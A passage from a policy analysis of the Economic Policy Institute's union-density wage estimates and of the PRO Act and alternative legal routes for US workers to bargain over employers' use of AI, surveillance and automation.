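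The two versions produce very different estimates for a state with weak unions. In EPI's state-by-state results, Virginia goes from 4.9% to 15.5%, an increase of 10.6 points. At the average rate of 0.72% per point, that raises the median wage by 7.6%. With the split rates, the increase is a little under 2.5%, because 10.1 of those points fall below the threshold and add only 2.0%, while the last half point adds a little under 0.5%.

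| Change in density | Average rate | Split rates |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 4.9% to 15.5% | 7.6% | 2.5% |
| Texas, 4.6% to 14.0% | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| United States, 10% to 30% | 14.4% | 14.5% |

EPI used the average rate for its state results, which gives full-time workers in Virginia an estimated gain of about $4,500 a year. The split rates would cut that to roughly $1,500, and would cut the Texas estimate from $3,400 to about $950. These calculations use EPI's rounded rates and assume that the slope changes at 15% without a jump, but more exact figures would not close the gap.

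For the country as a whole, EPI's split rates and its average rate give almost exactly the same gain. Under the split rates, raising union density from 10% to 15% adds 1%, and raising it from 15% to 30% adds 13.5%. Each point below 15% adds less than the average rate implies and each point above it adds more, so the differences cancel out over this range. This undercuts EPI's statement that its estimates "likely understate" the gains because density is starting from such a low level. The split rates give no reason to think that the national estimate of 14.5% is too low, and they suggest that EPI's state figures are much too high.

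### What state reforms could add

Those state figures come from a scenario with two changes in the law. The first would make state and local governments bargain with public employees who choose a union, which 24 states don't require. The second would repeal "right-to-work" laws in 27 states. These laws bar contracts that make every covered worker contribute to the cost of representation. The Economic Policy Institute estimates that public-sector union density would rise from 16.7% to 46.7% in those 24 states, and private-sector density from 3.4% to 8.8% in the 27 right-to-work states. National density would rise from 9.9% to 14.4%.

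EPI gets these numbers by taking union density for each industry and occupation in states with stronger union laws and applying it to the states with weaker ones. This assumes that the law accounts for all of the remaining difference in density between, say, a hospital in South Carolina and one in New York. The estimate doesn't include how long the change would take. EPI calls it conservative because it assumes no union growth in the 23 states with stronger laws.

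Wisconsin's history fits the scenario well. The state ended its duty to bargain with public employees in 2011 and passed a right-to-work law in 2015, and union density fell from 14% to 7%. EPI's method would return it to 14.0%. The estimate for South Carolina is harder to believe. EPI projects that density there would rise from 2.6% to 14.8%, although it was only about 8% in 1979. EPI could reply that hostile laws were already holding unions back then, but its method can't separate the effect of those laws from everything else that makes South Carolina different.

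Even if the scenario is right, unionization would rise by less than a quarter of the amount needed to reach 30%, and it would remain just below 15%, the level at which EPI expects the larger wage gains to begin. EPI therefore also wants federal legislation, including the PRO Act.

### What these numbers leave out about AI

These models all measure wages, and none estimates how union density affects the way employers use AI. The tripling report also does not estimate how many more AI clauses a larger membership would win. The wage data stop in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

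The wage results still bear on EPI's broader argument that bargaining power decides who gains from technology. EPI comes closest to testing this argument when it compares how much of each state's productivity growth since 1979 went to typical workers. Where union density fell by one point less, that share was 0.55 points higher on average. This is a correlation without controls, and changes in density account for only about 17% of the variation between states.

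EPI describes the states with smaller declines as places where unions "remained stronger", but a state can also have a small decline because it had few union members to lose. Mississippi's union density fell by 7.4 points and is now 5.5%, yet 36.1% of the state's productivity growth went to typical workers. In New York, where density is still 20.8%, the share was 14.5%. Mississippi supports EPI's correlation but is hardly an example of strong unions securing the gains from technology.

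## The PRO Act and other legal routes to bargaining over AI

Even unionised workers can't always make their employer negotiate over AI. The National Labor Relations Act (NLRA), the 1935 law that governs union organising and bargaining for most US private-sector workers, requires employers to bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Lawyers call these mandatory subjects of bargaining. An employer can refuse to discuss other subjects, and under the Supreme Court's 1958 *Borg-Warner* decision, neither side may hold up a contract over them.

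### What an employer must bargain over today

Monitoring is fairly clearly a mandatory subject of bargaining. In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the NLRA, ruled that a company had to bargain over hidden cameras in the workplace, partly because people could lose their jobs because of the footage. Software that times workers and flags the slow ones for discipline looks much the same.

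The law is less settled on technology that replaces workers. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer had to bargain before giving its maintenance work to a contractor, whose employees would do the same jobs in the same plant. But Justice Potter Stewart wrote in an influential concurrence that the ruling did not cover a decision to "invest in labor-saving machinery", which he thought belonged to management. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Court held that a cleaning company did not have to bargain over its decision to drop a nursing home as a client, even though it dismissed the employees who worked there. The Court required bargaining over such decisions, which change the business and also eliminate jobs, only where the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. In a footnote, it left automation to be judged on its own facts.

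An employer that can make a decision alone must still bargain over its effects. Suppose a unionised insurer buys one program that times its claims staff and another that settles simple claims without them. It almost certainly has to bargain before it uses the timing program. It can argue that buying the second program is an investment decision. If that is right, it has to bargain only over effects such as severance, retraining and the order of layoffs.

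A union may also have given up in its contract the right to bargain over AI. Many contracts contain a management-rights clause that lets the employer change equipment or methods. How specific the clause must be to waive bargaining depends on who sits on the Board. The Board relaxed the test in employers' favour in 2019 and tightened it again in December 2024.

The law requires employers to bargain but doesn't require them to agree. If good-faith bargaining reaches a genuine deadlock, called an impasse, the employer can put its final offer into effect. A union that objects to monitoring software can demand information about it and delay it, but usually can't veto it.

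New unions are in a weaker position because they have no contract yet. Bloomberg Law calculated in 2022 that reaching a first contract took 465 days on average. The NLRA sets no deadline for reaching one and imposes no fines for bargaining in bad faith, and in *H. K. Porter* (1970) the Supreme Court held that the Board can't order an employer to accept a contract term. Delay also helps an employer that wants to get rid of the union. Workers can generally petition for a vote to remove it starting a year after the Board certifies it, and by then many of its original supporters may have left.

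### What the PRO Act would change

The Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act is a bill that would make private-sector unions easier to form and penalise employers who break labour law. The latest version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Richard L. Trumka Protecting the Right to Organize Act of 2025* (2025). Its most important change for AI is probably a short amendment that would require employers to keep existing terms and conditions in place "pending an agreement". The amendment is meant to stop employers from declaring an impasse and imposing new terms, according to the sponsors' guide, the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Protecting the Right to Organize Act of 2025 Section by Section*. A company that wanted to introduce automated discipline would need the union's consent, however long the talks lasted.

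The bill sets a timetable for first contracts. Talks must start within 10 days of a written request. After 90 days either side can ask for a federal mediator, and if mediation doesn't produce an agreement within 30 days, the dispute goes to a panel of three arbitrators. The two sides have 14 days to choose the panel, which normally has up to 120 days to write a contract that binds both for two years. The process would take about nine months at most, unless the parties agreed to extend it or extraordinary circumstances delayed the panel.

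Arbitration would get new unions a contract, but not necessarily one that covers AI. The bill lists five factors on which the panel must base its decision:

- the employer's finances
- the size and type of the business
- the cost of living
- whether employees can support their families on what they earn
- the pay and benefits at similar employers

Nearly all of these are about money. A panel could include a clause on surveillance, but the list gives it little reason to.

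The PRO Act would also ban employers from hiring permanent replacements for strikers and from locking workers out before any strike begins, both of which are now legal. It would legalise secondary strikes, in which one company's workers put pressure on another company. The bill doesn't address software that does strikers' work during a walkout, so a court would have to decide whether a company that kept the software afterwards had "permanently replaced" anyone.

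Other provisions would bring more people under the law. Under the bill's "ABC test," anyone who performs a service would count as an employee unless they work free of the company's control, outside its usual business, and in an established trade of their own. The bill would also make two companies joint employers if they share control over working conditions, even indirectly. That could matter a great deal for algorithmic management. For example, if a delivery driver works for a small subcontractor but gets routes and scores from a retailer's software, the driver's union would have a good case for bargaining with the retailer, because the retailer controls the software.

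The PRO Act would make union campaigns harder to defeat. It would ban compulsory anti-union meetings and add fines of up to $50,000 per violation, or $100,000 for some repeat offences. If an employer's misconduct may have changed an election's result, the Board could certify the union based on cards signed by a majority of workers.

The PRO Act does not make AI a mandatory subject of bargaining. It leaves the phrase "terms and conditions of employment" unchanged, so the uncertainty about automation after *First National Maintenance* would remain. Algorithms appear only in a provision ordering a government study of the bill's new definitions of employer and employee, which must include their effect on the "use of technology or algorithms". The bill would mostly widen access to bargaining and give unions more leverage in negotiations, and unions would decide whether to use that leverage on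 AI.

### How EPI's programme has developed

EPI has consistently put the PRO Act first. In September 2024, Oakford and colleagues set out three pillars: making collective bargaining easier; reducing AI-specific barriers to worker voice and strengthening employment protections; and giving more help to workers who leave or lose a job. Worker voice means workers having a say in how their workplace is run, including which technology it uses. The first pillar paired the PRO Act with the Public Service Freedom to Negotiate Act, which would guarantee bargaining rights to government employees, whom the NLRA doesn't cover.

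Oakford and colleagues were open to smaller steps, including bargaining rights "limited to AI-related issues". They also wanted a public database of employers' disclosures about AI, so that unions and researchers could find patterns no single worker would see. But they warned that exploitative employers would benefit if reformers neglected older problems to concentrate on AI.

EPI then took a more specific position in *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, its joint recommendations with the Center for American Progress, the Congressional Progressive Caucus Center and the National Employment Law Project. The paper keeps the three pillars but recommends that Congress consider clarifying workers' right to bargain about AI. It also calls for bans on facial and emotional recognition at work and on using AI to fire or discipline people without human involvement. These proposals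 are somewhat at odds with EPI's "whack-a-mole" warning about rules aimed at one tool. For example, employers that used AI in such decisions would have to give workers adequate warning before firing them and a chance to correct faulty data, but the proposal would not require this of a manager who decided without AI.

The Economic Policy Institute's April 2026 letter to Congress, *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation*, mentions neither the PRO Act nor collective bargaining. The signatories mainly demand that federal AI law be "a floor, not a ceiling", leaving states free to go further. They also attack a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump tried to block state AI laws. They include consumer, civil rights and AI safety groups as well as unions, so the letter may reflect only what all 40 could agree on.

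Bargaining became the focus again on 30 November 2026, when the Economic Policy Institute published *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, by Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders. It is part of a series that EPI produces with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, Workshop and We Build Progress, the same three groups that helped lead the letter. Poydock and Sanders argue that workers are best placed to identify how AI affects their jobs and that unions let them win the protections they need. They recommend strengthening collective bargaining through bills "like the PRO Act". The first brief in the series covered unemployment insurance and the wider safety net, which would also help workers without a union.

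### Alternatives to the PRO Act

| Route | Whom it would reach | EPI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit right to bargain over AI | Workers who have a union | Supports as an incremental step |
| Arbitration of first contracts | Workers who have just formed a union | Supports, with a guaranteed raise |
| Sectoral bargaining | Everyone in an industry, including non-members | Supports alongside workplace bargaining |
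| Rules on surveillance and automated firing | Employees with or without a union | Supports alongside bargaining |

An explicit right to bargain over AI would fill the gap that the PRO Act leaves. Congress could make the adoption of AI a mandatory subject of bargaining, so the insurer in the earlier example would have to negotiate over the claims program itself as well as severance. On its own, this right would do nothing for the large majority of workers who have no union, and employers could still impose their final offer at impasse. The right would be much more powerful combined with the PRO Act.

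The Faster Labor Contracts Act takes up one part of the PRO Act, the timetable for first contracts. Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced it in March 2025 with Democrats including Cory Booker. The Economic Policy Institute's 2026 report on tripling union membership goes further, proposing that every arbitrated first contract include a cost-of-living raise. At 3%, the raise would be worth roughly $2,000 a year to a typical worker. A guaranteed raise would make organising more attractive, but it would also leave arbitrators less free to consider what a struggling employer can afford.

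Sectoral bargaining, which sets terms for a whole industry instead of one employer or workplace, has attracted the most interest lately. Aurelia Glass argues for it in the Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* (October 2026), saying that union density alone is sometimes not enough. A month later Patrick Oakford, who was lead author on EPI's 2024 report, argued in the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* that Congress should let states set up bargaining over AI between unions and groups of employers.

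States can't do this now for most private-sector workers because the NLRA overrides, or preempts, state laws on union bargaining. The Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2025), a research centre at Harvard Law School, explains that states can create standards boards, on which representatives of workers, employers and the public set or recommend minimum terms for an industry. California and New York have also passed "trigger laws" that would apply their own versions of the NLRA if federal enforcement collapsed. The Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2026) reports that federal courts have provisionally blocked most of both laws.

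The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) supports sectoral bargaining. Its *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* notes that unions can already ask employers to bargain as a group but can't insist on it. Hollywood's industry-wide AI clauses therefore depend on the studios' willingness to negotiate together. EPI would let unions choose larger, multi-employer units unless employers could show a compelling reason against them. It also thinks that large-scale sectoral bargaining probably requires a lot of organising first, since somebody has to represent the workers. The Nation's *Silicon Valley's Offer of Sectoral Bargaining Is a Trick* makes this point more sharply, arguing that German and Swedish workers won their standards by fighting for them. The need to organise first is a particular difficulty for bargaining over AI. Unions have so few members in finance that a sectoral agreement for banks would have hardly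 anyone behind it.

The only sectoral bargaining laws in the country cover rideshare drivers, whom states can regulate because the companies treat them as contractors outside the NLRA. In May 2026, a union won the right to represent every rideshare driver in Massachusetts. EPI supports both these laws and the PRO Act, but they could conflict. If the PRO Act's ABC test made the drivers employees under the NLRA, federal law might preempt the Massachusetts system. The bill protects state definitions of "employee" for wages, hours, workers' compensation and unemployment insurance, but not for collective bargaining.

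Direct rules would help people who have no prospect of a union. Oakford and colleagues reviewed several such bills, including the No Robot Bosses Act, which would make employers explain automated decisions, and the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, which would limit firings over quotas that workers had never seen. EPI cautions that such rights need someone to enforce them, so it wants workers to be able to sue. Agency guidance is a weaker substitute. In 2024 Oakford and colleagues pointed to a memo from the Board's general counsel on surveillance that could violate workers' rights, but the acting general counsel withdrew it in February 2025.

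### Objections from employers and economists

Opponents of the PRO Act say it would eliminate jobs. My Private Ballot's *Protecting the Right to Organize Act*, a campaign page against the bill, puts the loss in the millions. Research on union elections is more mixed. David Lee and Alexandre Mas found in 2012 that a union victory lowered a company's market value by about 10% on average. In a 2004 study, John DiNardo and Lee compared workplaces where unions narrowly won elections with those where they narrowly lost, and found little effect on business survival or employment. EPI can use that result against the forecast of mass job losses, and it fits EPI's argument that employers can pay more without cutting jobs. But DiNardo and Lee also found little effect on wages, which is at odds with EPI's expectation that unionisation brings large raises.

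Economists also worry that unions discourage investment. A firm that expects to share the gains from new technology with a union has less reason to buy it. This objection is strongest for contract renewals. The PRO Act's ban on imposing terms would cover them, but the bill provides arbitration only for first contracts, so a later dispute over monitoring software could drag on with no neutral party to end it. If Congress also made all AI a mandatory subject of bargaining, a union could block software that does its members' work, even if customers would gain a lot from it.

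EPI's reply draws on its distinction between technology that raises output and technology that only squeezes workers, such as the black box in trucks. Slowing the second kind does the economy little harm. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* adds that bargaining and minimum standards can push firms towards uses of AI that build workers' skills, and offers a case study of Deutsche Telekom in Germany. This is a good defence of bargaining over surveillance, but it works less well for automation, because union members have reason to resist a machine that replaces them however productive it is. EPI seems willing to accept some delay, since it has floated a tax to slow the use of AI. An arbitration clause for renewals would address much of the objection, though it would also take away some of the unions' leverage.

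Freelancers and the companies that hire them object to the ABC test, which resembles California's contested law on independent contractors, AB 5. The House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Protecting the Right to Organize Act of 2025 FAQs* says that the bill changes only union and bargaining rights, and leaves laws on wages, overtime and unemployment insurance alone. That makes it much narrower than AB 5. A company might still drop some freelancers to avoid bargaining with them. EPI is concerned instead that AI is helping businesses move work into insecure gig jobs where people have no right to bargain.

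The bill would also override state right-to-work laws. Opponents say nobody should have to pay a union to keep a job, and states should decide the matter. The sponsors reply that a union must by law represent everyone in the bargaining unit, so those who don't pay get the benefits at their colleagues' expense. EPI agrees with the sponsors and wants to end right-to-work laws. In its April letter, however, EPI defended states' freedom to regulate AI. It can reconcile the two positions by treating federal law as a minimum of protection for workers, but supporters of right-to-work laws think those laws protect workers too.

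### Prospects in the new Congress

The House passed the PRO Act 224–194 in February 2020 and 225–206 in March 2021. The Senate has never voted on it. LegiScan's *Richard L. Trumka Protecting the Right to Organize Act of 2025* (2025) lists 217 sponsors for the current House bill, two of them Republicans, and LegiScan lists 46 for the Senate version. Both bills were still in committee in August 2026, and they expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

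Democrats will then control both houses. *There's Never Been a Better Time to Pass the PRO Act*, a December 2026 opinion piece for *In These Times* by the organisers Rand Wilson and Peter Olney, urges them to pass a stronger bill. Wilson and Olney want "card check", which would require an employer to recognise a union once a majority of workers had signed cards. The PRO Act keeps the secret ballot and uses cards only after employer misconduct. Adding card check would help workers organise, but it would also make Republican votes harder to win.

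The bill's supporters would need some of those votes. Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, and the current version has 46 sponsors. Democrats could change that rule, or put parts of the bill into a budget measure that needs only a simple majority. The House tried the second approach in 2021 with fines for labour law violations, but the package died in the Senate. In Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026), Lauren McFerran, who once chaired the labour board and now runs the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, described federal progress on AI at work as "baby steps" and blamed the industry's lobbying budgets.

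Any bill would then need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. In 2020 the White House said his advisers would recommend vetoing the PRO Act. His choice for labour secretary in 2025, Lori Chavez-DeRemer, had co-sponsored it in Congress, but at her confirmation hearing she said she no longer supported the part that overrides right-to-work laws. The Faster Labor Contracts Act probably has a better chance because it would not override those laws and has Republican sponsors in the Senate. It would shorten the wait for a first contract but would not add AI to the subjects an employer has to discuss.
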